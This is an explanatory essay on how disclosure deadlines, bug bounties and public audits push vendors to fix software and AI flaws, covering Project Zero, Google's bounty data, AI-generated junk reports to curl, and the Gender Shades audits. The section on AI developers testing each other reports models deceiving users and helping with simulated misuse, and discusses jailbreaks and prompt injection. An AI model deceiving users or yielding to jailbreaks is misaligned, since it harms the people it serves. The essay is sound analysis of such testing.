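| None | Day 190 | $0.19 million | $1.90 million | $2.09 million |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $0.40 million | $0.90 million | $1.30 million |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $0.60 million | $0.60 million | $1.20 million |
| 30 days | Day 60 | $0.60 million | $3.30 million | $3.90 million |

The vendor bears 10 percent of the damage in every row. A deadline works by making delay more harmful, and the extra harm never happens if the vendor meets it. In the last row the vendor misses the deadline, because finishing in 30 days would cost it more than its share of the damage from taking 60. Users are then exposed for a month to attackers who know about the flaw, which is a worse result than having no deadline.

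When Silvanovich asked vendors about shorter deadlines, some raised much the same worry, warning that a company unable to meet a deadline might stop trying. Partly for this reason, Project Zero is shortening the period in steps to give vendors time to speed up. In the example, a 30-day deadline would work if patches cost a quarter as much, because the vendor would then finish on day 30.

Arora, Telang and Xu also found that vendors given more time do not always write better patches. Because some users can protect themselves before a patch is released, for instance by switching off the affected feature, the public body can set a shorter deadline. Users without such a workaround may end up worse off as a result.

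### Evidence that deadlines speed up repairs

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested how publishing a flaw affects when vendors patch it. They combined records, mostly from the early 2000s, from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that collected vulnerability reports. They estimated that when an unpatched flaw became public, the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. If the daily chance of a patch rose from 1 percent to 2.5 percent, for example, the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40.

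Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors responded faster than closed-source ones. Vendors responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC had published the flaw. A second set of data gave consistent results. But the flaws that became public were not a random sample, and finders may have been more likely to publish flaws that vendors were about to fix anyway or that attackers had started to use. The study is therefore good evidence that publicity speeds up repairs, but the size of the effect is less certain.

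Project Zero's own records cover how vendors responded to the threat of publication as well as to publication itself. Schoen (2022) counted 376 flaws that the team reported under its 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 of them and declined to fix 14, and the other 11 were still open.

| Vendor | Fixed by day 90 | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 24 of 25 | 25 |
| Google | 53 of 56 | 44 |
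| Mozilla | 9 of 10 | 46 |
| Adobe | 15 of 19 | 65 |
| Apple | 73 of 84 | 69 |
| Samsung | 8 of 10 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 61 of 80 | 83 |
| Oracle | 3 of 7 | 109 |

Much of the difference comes from how companies ship software. Microsoft releases most of its patches once a month, which Schoen suspects is why it often went past the deadline. WebKit, the open-source engine in Apple's Safari browser, had a public patch an average of about 12 days after a report, but users then waited another 61 days for a version that contained it. For Google's Chrome, the figures were 5 and 25 days.

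Vendors took an average of 67 days to fix flaws reported in 2019, 54 days for those reported in 2020 and 52 for those reported in 2021. Schoen cautions that the samples are small and that the researchers' choice of targets can shift the averages. Vendors may also treat Project Zero's reports better than other people's because they know the team will publish.

By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws and published 95 of them without a patch, so by its count vendors fixed 95.5 percent in time. That figure leaves out reports that vendors declined to act on, and it is weak evidence of how vendors handle flaws that other people report. Vendors told Silvanovich that strict deadlines push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reports ahead of more serious ones, so part of the improvement may come from that reordering.

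As of November 3, 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 closed reports from that year, which vendors had handled in 48 days on average. Another 44 were open and within their deadlines, and six were overdue. Five of the overdue flaws were in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones, including three that the team had reported in March. According to *Reporting Transparency 2025*, Google also took about 200 days to fix three flaws reported in June 2025 in BigWave, a video component of its phones. The team evidently doesn't hide its employer's failures, but a deadline doesn't always get a flaw fixed, even when the people who found it work for the vendor.

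### Whether finding flaws makes software safer

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), the security engineer Eric Rescorla questioned whether people should search for software flaws at all. A flaw that no attacker knows about does no harm. Announcing a patch tells attackers where to look, and many users install patches late or never, so a repair can lead to attacks that would not otherwise have happened. Rescorla argued that searching is worthwhile only if attackers would soon have found the same flaws, or if flaws are scarce enough that fixing some makes the next one noticeably harder to find. He found little sign of scarcity in records for four operating systems, because he could not rule out that people kept finding flaws at the same rate as the software aged.

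Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter replied with a closer study of one operating system, OpenBSD, in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They traced each reported flaw back to the version in which it first appeared, covering 15 versions over seven and a half years. This let them separate old flaws from those introduced with new code, which can hide any improvement in the existing code. Of the reported flaws, 62 percent dated from before the study began. Reports of these old flaws became significantly rarer over time, but it took at least 2.6 years to find half of them.

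OpenBSD's developers give security unusually high priority, so other software may improve more slowly. The decline could also mean that people were searching the old code less. Still, the study is evidence against the claim that repairs don't noticeably reduce the supply of flaws. In separate work, Ozment found that independent researchers had reported the same Microsoft flaws often enough to make rediscovery a realistic danger.

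AI has since strengthened one part of Rescorla's argument and weakened another. Using AI, Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year, according to Silvanovich, so the supply of flaws was evidently much larger than earlier searches suggested. But attackers can use the same tools, so it is dangerous to leave a flaw alone and hope that nobody else notices it. They can also study a patch and work out almost at once how to attack people who haven't installed it. It is too early to know whether automated searching will eventually use up the supply of flaws, but the case for slow repairs has become very weak.

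### Who pays for the searching

Google pays Project Zero's researchers a salary, so they don't have to weigh two weeks of unpaid work against the chance of a bounty. A vendor is also less likely to sue Google than a small company like MedSec. In return, Google gets safer software for its users, most of whom reach its services through products it doesn't control. A flaw in Windows or an iPhone can expose a Gmail account however well Google protects its servers.

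In late 2009, attackers broke into Google's network using a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had known about for months. Google could not fix Microsoft's browser, but it was in a position to embarrass vendors that were slow to fix flaws.

Exposing rivals' flaws may also bring Google business. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) argued that Google benefits whenever the team lowers confidence in competitors' products. In another comment, a reader noted that half of the flaws then listed under the new policy were in Google's own products, and called equal treatment critical to the team's credibility. Both points can be true. Vendors could dismiss the reports much more easily if the team spared Google.

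Everyone who uses the repaired software benefits from Project Zero's work, including companies that contribute nothing, so economists would expect firms to do too little of it. Few firms are as rich as Google or depend on so many other companies' products. Project Zero is therefore hard to copy in industries where no single company would gain so much from its rivals fixing their products.

### Why AI developers seldom expose each other

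AI developers have the skill and money to test one another's models, and OpenAI and Anthropic did so by agreement in the summer of 2025. Each ran its safety tests on the other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results on August 27. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or planning attacks. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but also made more mistakes.

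The exercise gave both companies an outside view of their products but put little pressure on either to change them. Neither company gave the other a deadline for fixing anything. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 three weeks before the results came out, so some of the findings concerned models it was already replacing.

Anthropic went further in October 2025, releasing an automated testing tool called Petri and its results for 14 models from several developers. It reported worrying rates of deception toward users in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the safest overall, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Readers have some reason to be suspicious of that ranking because Anthropic designed the test, although it published the tool so that others could repeat the work.

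Such comparisons are still far from a Project Zero for AI, probably in large part because of the developers' incentives. Google needs Windows to be secure because its customers use Windows. A jailbreak of Claude puts OpenAI's customers in little danger, so OpenAI would be paying for tests that mostly benefited Anthropic's users. Most models also share the same kinds of flaw, so a developer that exposes a rival's flaws can expect the rival to expose its own in return. Customers who can't judge a model's safety for themselves may also treat the accusation as advertising.

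Contracts are a smaller obstacle than they might seem. Developers commonly forbid competitors from using their models to build rival products, and Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 over such a dispute. But Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

In 2027 Anthropic will start giving other companies 30 days to fix serious flaws in ordinary software, but neither it nor any other leading developer is known to set deadlines for fixing bad behavior in a rival's model. Self-interest may be part of the reason, but a deadline would also be much harder to apply to a model.

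### What a deadline needs

Project Zero can set a deadline because it usually reports a specific bug, and the vendor can patch it and test the fix. A memory error in a video decoder, for example, is in particular lines of code, and once a programmer corrects them, the file that used to crash the program no longer does. A jailbreak can't be traced to particular lines in this way, and blocking one wording leaves its paraphrases working, so finder and vendor could reasonably disagree about whether the flaw was that wording or the model's general tendency to answer such requests.

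If a flaw has no complete fix, as with prompt injection, a deadline would make it public before a patch existed. The 30-day limit did the same in the earlier example, but here users could wait years for the patch.

Repairs are also hard to check. A model can respond differently to the same input, so neither the finder nor the vendor has an obvious point at which to call a flaw fixed. Suppose a jailbreak used to succeed in 40 percent of attempts and now succeeds in 1 percent. A tester who tries it 100 times has a 37 percent chance of seeing no successes and concluding that the vendor has fixed it. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent, the tester would need about 300 failed attempts in a row. Even at a 1 percent success rate, a million attempts would produce 10,000 harmful answers.

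Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero and vendors have often exchanged several messages before agreeing that a flaw was fixed, and that code running on a vendor's own servers is especially hard to judge. The team publishes on schedule and leaves the question open, which works tolerably well when most flaws can be fixed and publishing the others does little damage.

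Project Zero defends that last assumption by arguing that its reports usually describe only one link in a chain of flaws. Building a working attack from that one flaw would take considerable skill, and someone that skilled could probably have found another way in. The team adds that opportunistic attackers prefer published flaws that take little further work. Jailbreaks fit that description, since anyone can paste a published prompt into a chatbot. A developer could publish a general account and withhold the prompt, but outsiders would then struggle to check the claim, as they did with Muddy Waters' report on St. Jude.

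AI vendors that run models on their own servers have an advantage over makers of ordinary software because they can update a model for every user at once, without the two-month wait that Safari's users had. Developers can't do this for models that anyone can download, because they can't recall the copies. Some researchers have proposed a clearinghouse that would pass reports of AI flaws between developers, much as CERT/CC does for software. It could spread warnings quickly, but it would need a way to decide when a vendor had fixed the problem.

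Deadlines remain practical for flaws in the ordinary software around a model. If a missing permission check lets one customer read another's conversations, whoever finds the bug can describe it, the vendor can add the check, and both can repeat the same request to see whether it still exposes the conversations.

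## Google's 2024 reward increase: what higher bounties buy

Google pays Project Zero's researchers a salary, but it also pays bounties to outsiders who find flaws in its products. In July 2024 it raised the top reward in its main bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010. This is a good test of whether people find more flaws when a vendor pays more, because the increase was large, it took effect on a known date, and two other Google programs kept their old reward amounts.

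### How a report becomes a payment

A finder sends Google a description of the flaw and the steps that reproduce it. A security engineer then triages the report by repeating those steps and judging whether the result is a security problem and how serious it is. This can take a couple of weeks. The engineer closes the report if the product is working as intended, if Google already knows about the flaw, or if the possible harm is small enough that Google would rather accept the risk. If another outsider reported the flaw earlier, the new report is a duplicate and normally earns nothing. If the report is accepted, the engineer passes the bug to the team that can fix it and a panel decides on the reward, usually within two or three weeks.

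The reward for a flaw depends on what an attacker could do with it and which product it affects. Google sorts its products into tiers, from Tier 0, where a flaw could do the most damage, to Tier 3, which includes acquired companies and low-priority products. The 2024 increase raised rewards far more for the top tiers than for the bottom ones.

| What an attacker could do | Most sensitive products, before | After | Lowest-priority products, before | After |
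|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run code on Google's servers | $31,337 | $101,010 | $1,337–$5,000 | $1,337–$5,000 |
| Run code in a victim's browser | $7,500 | $20,000 | $100 | $200 |

A finder cannot count on any of these sums, because the work comes first:

expected reward = chance that Google accepts the report × chance of being first × amount

Suppose a finder suspects a serious Tier 0 flaw but would need eight weeks to prove it, which is $24,000 of work at the $3,000 a week assumed earlier. If the report has a 50 percent chance of being accepted and a 70 percent chance of being first, the old top reward was worth about $11,000 on average and the new one is worth about $35,400. The work would therefore have been worth doing only after the increase in July 2024.

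### What the extra money bought

Researchers later used Google's records to see whether finders had behaved this way. For the main program, the records cover more than 900 bugs that nearly 500 finders reported in 2023 and 2024. The researchers compared this program with the two whose rewards had not changed.

The study's main measure is elasticity, which compares the response in quantity with the change in price:

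elasticity = percentage change in bugs per month ÷ percentage change in reward per bug

If rewards rise by 50 percent and finders report 25 percent more bugs, the elasticity is 0.5. An elasticity above 1 means that bug reports rise by a larger percentage than rewards. The study used the average reward Google paid, not the maximum it advertised.

| Bugs counted | Extra bugs per month | Elasticity | 95 percent interval |
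|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 13 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Tier 0, the most sensitive targets | 3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| Reports of high merit | 4 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| High or critical severity | 6 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |

Finders reported about six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. The monthly rate rose tenfold, while the average reward for such a bug rose 124 percent, from $7,417 to $16,626. Because there were so few bugs at the start, a handful more or less would greatly change the percentage increase in reports, so the interval is wide. It still lies entirely above 1, unlike the interval for high-merit reports.

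The number of bugs of all kinds that Google received each month rose 37 percent, from 35.4 to 48.3, while the average reward rose 177 percent, from $1,507 to $4,175. Google's monthly spending on rewards therefore grew from roughly $53,000 to $202,000. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in bugs, each of the 13 extra bugs cost Google about $11,500, because it also paid more for the 35 it would have received anyway.

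### Why the measures disagree

The elasticities of 7.24 and 0.26 both describe important bugs, but they define importance differently. Tier describes the target of an attack, severity describes what the attack can do, and merit is the reviewers' mark for an exceptionally good report. A severe flaw in a low-priority product counts as severe, but its reward barely changed in July 2024. Tier 0 rewards rose the most, so a response should show up there.

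The mix of reports changed in the same direction. Tier 0's share of all bugs grew from about 1 percent to about 7 percent, while the share in Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google products, fell by roughly half. Tier 2 rewards had also gone up, so finders seem to have responded to the difference in rewards between tiers as well as to the size of the rewards.

Part of the disagreement comes from using the average reward to measure price. In the two comparison programs, the average reward rose by 76 percent although Google had not changed their price lists. The average changes whenever finders submit a more valuable mix of bugs, so it partly reflects their choices. The advertised maximum for Tier 0 rose by 222 percent, and dividing by that figure instead gives an elasticity of about 4. The response is still large, but 7.24 is not a sound basis for predicting what the next doubling of rewards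 would bring.

### What the design cannot show

Whether the reward caused the overall rise of 13 bugs a month is less certain. If reports were already increasing, the average after July would have been higher anyway. The study fitted one trend line to the months before the change and another to the months after it, then measured the gap between them in July 2024. For all bugs, the gap was again about 13 a month, but the 95 percent interval, −2.5 to 28.6, included zero. For Tier 0, the gap was about two bugs a month, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 200 times if the reward had made no difference.

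A difficult flaw can take months to find, so higher rewards could work without causing an immediate jump in reports in July. High-merit reports show no clear jump that month but rise more steeply afterward, as expected if finders started harder projects that summer.

In October 2024, Google moved its Cloud products, which had accounted for about 40 percent of the bugs, into a separate program with similar rewards. In the study's analysis without Cloud, the overall rise disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs remained. There is therefore fairly good evidence that higher rewards brought in more valuable bugs, but only weak evidence that they brought in more bugs overall.

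The study counted how many flaws were reported but not how many were fixed, and it could not establish whether Google's own engineers would soon have found the same flaws. It also covered only six months at the new prices. The numbers of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off in late 2025, perhaps because finders had already found the easier ones, but so much else had changed by then that the cause cannot be determined from the records.

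### Who responded

Google received better bugs after the increase both because its regular finders worked on harder problems and because new people arrived. The study defined veterans as everyone who had reported to the program before the increase. Veterans found fewer bugs in total afterward, which is normal because some finders always leave. But they found more Tier 0 bugs and more high-merit bugs than before, so those who stayed had evidently shifted their effort toward these bugs.

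The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, and most newcomers never find a product bug. But after the increase, a few newcomers were extremely productive. They did not come from Google's other bounty programs, because hardly anyone moved between programs.

The supply of this kind of skilled work therefore depends on what it pays, at least for the most valuable flaws. A small number of people already had the skill, and $101,010 was enough to make Google's most sensitive products worth their time. Publicity about the new rewards did not produce many new experts. A vendor that offers little or nothing for a type of flaw should expect the people with the skill to work on something else, and should not take their absence as a sign that the flaw is rare.

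### Buyers who want the flaw to last

A vendor may also have to compete with exploit brokers, who buy working attacks and resell them, mostly to governments. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised up to $3 million for an attack on Chrome and $5 million to $7 million for one on an iPhone. Google pays up to $250,000 for a chain of flaws that takes over Chrome, according to SecurityWeek. In 2026 Google set a top reward of $1.5 million for an attack that takes lasting control of a Pixel phone's security chip without the owner touching anything (Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*).

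These prices aren't for quite the same thing. A broker wants an exploit that works reliably, while a vendor will often pay a bounty for a flaw and a demonstration that it is real. Brokers also buy a much narrower range of flaws, so most finders never have the choice. But a broker's customers lose what they paid for as soon as the vendor releases a patch, so a sale to a broker gives everyone involved a reason to keep the flaw secret, which delays a repair that a bounty might have brought about.

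### When reports cost almost nothing to write

By 2025 anyone could ask a chatbot for a convincing report, which weakens the case for higher rewards because that case depends on such reports being hard to write. Suppose a program pays $10,000 and an invented report has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The report is worth $10 on average to its sender, who has spent a few cents and a minute or two on it. If an engineer needs a day to check each report, the program uses a thousand working days on average for every real flaw it finds this way. The sender does none of this checking, and a larger reward makes the problem worse by giving people more reason to send invented reports.

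The volunteers and freelancers who maintain curl met this problem early. Curl is a free program for transferring data, with many billions of installations, and from April 2019 the project paid bounties through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) described how the reports reached a security team of seven. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said the team received three or four reports a week, each of which took several members hours to days to assess. Many of the reports that year were made up. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examined one in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the crash had never happened.

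About 15 percent of the reports curl received in 2024 described a real vulnerability, compared with fewer than 5 percent in 2025. At one day of work per report, the team spent about seven days per real flaw in 2024 and more than 20 in 2025. If a day of an expert's time is worth $800, checking alone cost about $5,300 per real flaw in 2024 and more than $16,000 in 2025.

The curl project stopped paying bug bounties on January 31, 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) called the decision "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting." According to the project's new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the prospect of money had tempted people to invent problems, which overloaded the team.

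### Valid reports in the queue

The delay that worthless reports cause can do more damage than the cost of checking them. Suppose a team can check ten reports a week, in the order they arrive, and usually receives eight. Every report gets an answer within days. Then senders add 22 worthless reports a week, raising the total to 30. The backlog grows by 20 a week, and after ten weeks 200 reports are waiting. Someone who reports a serious flaw then will wait 20 weeks for anyone to read it, although the number of real flaws hasn't changed. The team can't move the good reports to the front because, like buyers in the used car market, it can't tell in advance which ones are good.

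Apple tried to limit its queue of bug reports by capping how many each finder could have open at once and imposing waiting periods, according to Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*. Apple confirmed the limits to the Financial Times and said that people still had to check every report (Chris (2026), in *Apple begrenzt Bugreports*).

The cap also blocked reports that Apple would have wanted. Bynario, an Italian security startup, used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 possible flaws in Apple's Mac software within three weeks. One, in the screen-sharing feature, could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Apple's system rejected the report because Bynario had reached its limit. Leong puts the flaw's estimated black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000, and Bynario could have sold it elsewhere. This account comes from Bynario, which benefits from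 the publicity. Even so, any cap on the number of reports will tend to restrict the most productive finders as well as the most careless ones. In Google's records, the most productive finders were the ones who made the higher rewards worthwhile.

On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software, one of the two comparison programs in the reward study. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid." Finders can still use some of Google's other programs, and the company has promised an update in early 2027. Keverenge (2026) noted in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had warned of invented and trivial bugs as early as March, in a year when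 it also praised AI as a way to find real ones.

### After the junk reports stopped

Curl's results after it ended its bounty partly support that decision. By April 2026, invented reports had almost disappeared and the share of real vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16 percent, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Google, which still paid bounties, was still receiving mostly invalid reports six months later. But AI models improved quickly over the same period, and curl also left HackerOne for a few weeks before returning, so ending the bounty may not be the only cause of the improvement.

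However, reports kept coming without a reward, at about twice the rate of 2025. When a report takes only a prompt or two to produce, professional credit or curiosity is enough reason to send it, and the reward matters much less than it did to the people who reported flaws to Google in 2024.

Accurate reports can overwhelm a small team too. Curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to give its maintainers a rest. When it reopened, fewer reports came than they had feared. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted seven in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. By October, though, about ten arrived each day during one particularly bad week (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). The project then decided to handle all but the most serious flaws in public so that outsiders could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities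 in the open*, conceded that this gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before users have the fix.

The effort now goes into assessing reports and writing fixes, as shown by the 45 supposed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanning service sent to curl in November. Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Nearly all of the reports were useful in some way, but the maintainers had to judge each one and write most of the fixes themselves. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still open.

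Google responded to the change in 2026 by cutting some Chrome rewards to a tenth of their former level and raising the top Android reward. It still expects its total payouts to exceed 2025's record $17.1 million. It now favors flaws that automated tools have trouble finding. This focus fits the results of its 2024 reward increase, which had much more effect on difficult flaws than on ordinary ones.

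A program could also require a deposit, say $50, that the finder loses if the report proves worthless. The invented report in the earlier example would then cost its sender almost $50 on average, for an expected reward of $10. The deposit would barely matter to a finder with a one in three chance of earning $10,000. But it would be a real obstacle for finders in poorer countries, and all finders would have to trust the vendor not to reject valid reports to keep the money.

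None of these measures pays for repairs, and few bounty programs were set up to do so. The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund to protect open-source programs, spent 80 percent of its payouts on finding flaws and 20 percent on fixing them, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). The program paused submissions in 2026 to reconsider how to spend its money. The 80/20 split made sense when finding a flaw took months of expert work, but a program that keeps it now will mostly add to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

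## Face-analysis audits: academics name the companies

Academics who expose flaws usually work for publications and reputation instead of bounties. In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, published an audit, or outside test, of face-analysis products from three companies. By the end of June, all three had released more accurate versions. A second audit that August tested the same products and two others that the first had not, so comparing the two groups gives some idea of how much being named mattered.

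### Photos of 1,270 politicians

Each product labeled photos of faces as male or female, and software developers paid to use it in their own apps. The photo collections researchers normally used to measure accuracy could hide serious errors. In IJB-A, a US government collection, only 4.4 percent of the people were darker-skinned women, so a product could mislabel every one of them and still score above 95 percent.

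Buolamwini and Gebru (*Gender Shades*, 2018) built a more balanced collection of faces from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries where many members were women and most people had either dark or light skin. A dermatologist sorted the faces into the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The study used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin colors.

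In April and May 2017, they ran the photos through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. The table gives the share of faces each product mislabeled.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
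| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

For women with the darkest of the six skin types, two of the products were wrong about 47 percent of the time, almost as often as a coin toss would be, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*.

Poor photos could have caused some of these errors, since the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistently good and included many people of both lighter and darker skin. The pattern was the same there. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on South African men or lighter-skinned women, but mislabeled 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women. So photo quality cannot fully explain the errors. Skin color may not fully explain them either, because the products' training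 photos may also have included too few people with certain facial features or hairstyles.

The companies had little reason to look for this flaw, because their customers were developers, who were usually not the people whose faces the software mislabeled. None of the three published accuracy figures from standard tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tested such software and reported in 2015 that nine programs were 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points less accurate on women than on men. But NIST used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of the ten locations it included was in Africa or the Caribbean.

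### The second audit

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the three companies on December 19, 2017, with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies 52 days later. This process resembled coordinated disclosure in security research, except that the companies had no deadline for fixing anything. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

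*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test on August 21, 2018, using the same photos. It added Rekognition, which Amazon was selling to police forces, and a product from Kairos, a small American firm.

| Product | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors on everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
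| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

About 271 of the photos showed darker-skinned women. Microsoft's mistakes on them fell from about 56 to about 4, and IBM's fell from about 94 to about 46. Every product still did worst on this group. In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini (2019) told Congress that even a gap of a few percentage points matters when companies use the software on millions of people.

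The improvements did not make the products noticeably worse for anyone else, and the overall error rate of each named product fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. In the vendor's inequality, this repair had a cost but did not reduce usefulness, so even modest embarrassment could have been enough to justify it.

### Whether being named made the difference

Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so how much they improved over the same period is unknown. They might have started out even worse and improved just as much. This missing baseline limits the comparison's value as a natural experiment, in which events happen to treat some companies differently from others and researchers compare the results.

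Amazon is unlikely to have improved as much as the three named companies. IBM, which improved least of the three, roughly halved its error rate on darker-skinned women. To match that, Amazon would have had to start at about 64 percent, which is worse than guessing. Kairos would have had to start at about 46 percent, which is possible but would have been the worst result of the five. General progress in the technology therefore probably does not explain all of the named companies' gains.

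With only five companies, however, luck is hard to rule out. There are ten ways to pick three companies out of five, so even if being named had no effect, there was a one in ten chance that the three named companies would have the three lowest error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru picked companies with large market shares and public demonstrations of their products, and such companies may have been quicker to improve their products even without being named.

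Kairos's founder responded publicly to the first audit and took the problem seriously, but six months later the company's product still mislabeled more than a fifth of the darker-skinned women. Knowing about a flaw may motivate a company less than being named in a newspaper beside its competitors, but Kairos was also a small firm and may have lacked the money to collect new photos.

IBM appears to have started work on its new model well before it received Buolamwini's results. Ruchir Puri, who led the design of IBM's Watson system, told MIT Media Lab that the company had spent eight or nine months on the model and that it "isn't specifically a response to her paper." That puts the start of the work in mid-2017. IBM did check the model against a version of Buolamwini's photo collection, so the audit may have affected what IBM measured more than its plans for the model.

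Microsoft's case is stronger. VentureBeat reported that in June 2018 the company retrained its product on a wider range of skin tones, genders and ages. Microsoft's announcement referred to the audit. The remedy, more varied training photos, was already well known and needed no technical advance. By the test set out at the start, this suggests that weak incentives were the main obstacle.

The companies might also have tuned their products to the test. Buolamwini and Raji had not given them the photos, but these were politicians' portraits from public websites, and the first paper described how to find them. IBM had rebuilt the collection. A product tuned this way could do well on these politicians and badly on everybody else.

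In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) used new photos to test whether the improvement extended beyond the politicians in the earlier audits. Microsoft's and Amazon's products labeled gender almost perfectly, so the improvement was real and did extend to other people. But when the same products estimated people's ages, their accuracy differed by about 29 percentage points between groups. The companies had fixed the task that auditors measured but left a similar problem in a related task. Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had named, still had a gap of 19.1 points in labeling gender.

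Clarifai's result is further evidence that general progress was not the main cause, since its product had had another year to benefit from that progress. Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women was 31.4 percent when Buolamwini and Raji tested its product, and by October 2019, nine months after they published, the product's labels were almost always right. That change is also suggestive, but its size is uncertain because the two tests used different photos. Together, the audits are fairly good evidence that naming a company speeds up repairs, though mostly of the exact fault named.

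### Amazon's objections

Amazon responded the next day with a post by Matt Wood, who managed AI at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Wood called the research misleading.

One complaint was that Buolamwini and Raji had tested an outdated version of Rekognition, because Amazon had improved it significantly in November 2018. The results were out of date by January 2019, but Amazon's customers had been using the older version in August. *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI* (O'Brien, 2019) reports that Buolamwini emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, that summer, so the company had some warning. There is no evidence that her email prompted the November update, but if it did, Amazon followed the same course as the other companies.

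Wood also objected that the researchers had not said how they treated the product's confidence scores, which estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Leaving out low-confidence answers can greatly change the error rate. Suppose a product labels 100 faces and gets 17 wrong, but gives only 60 of its labels a confidence score of at least 99 percent, and 2 of those 60 are wrong. Its error rate is 17 percent if every answer counts and 3.3 percent if only those 60 do. IBM similarly counted only answers above 99 percent confidence when it reported an error rate of 3.46 percent on darker-skinned women, compared with the 16.97 percent that Buolamwini and Raji measured.

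Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. A developer who discards uncertain answers would see something like IBM's figure but would get no answer for many faces, while one who accepts every label would see the auditors' figure. In the first audit, IBM's product was least confident about darker-skinned women, so a strict cutoff would have left them without an answer more often than other groups.

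Amazon's best argument was that facial analysis, which includes guessing someone's gender, is a different task from facial recognition, which matches a face to a name and is what police use. Poor performance on one does not prove poor performance on the other. *Note to Press* (2019), from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, made the same criticism of newspaper coverage, though it mistook IBM's 16.97 percent for a result of the first audit.

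In April 2019, 26 AI researchers, including Gebru and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, replied in an open letter. They argued that the two tasks are closely related and that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other," VentureBeat reported. NIST then tested 189 facial recognition programs and found that many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. NIST did not test Rekognition, so Amazon's objection still held for its own product, but the researchers' concern about the technology was justified.

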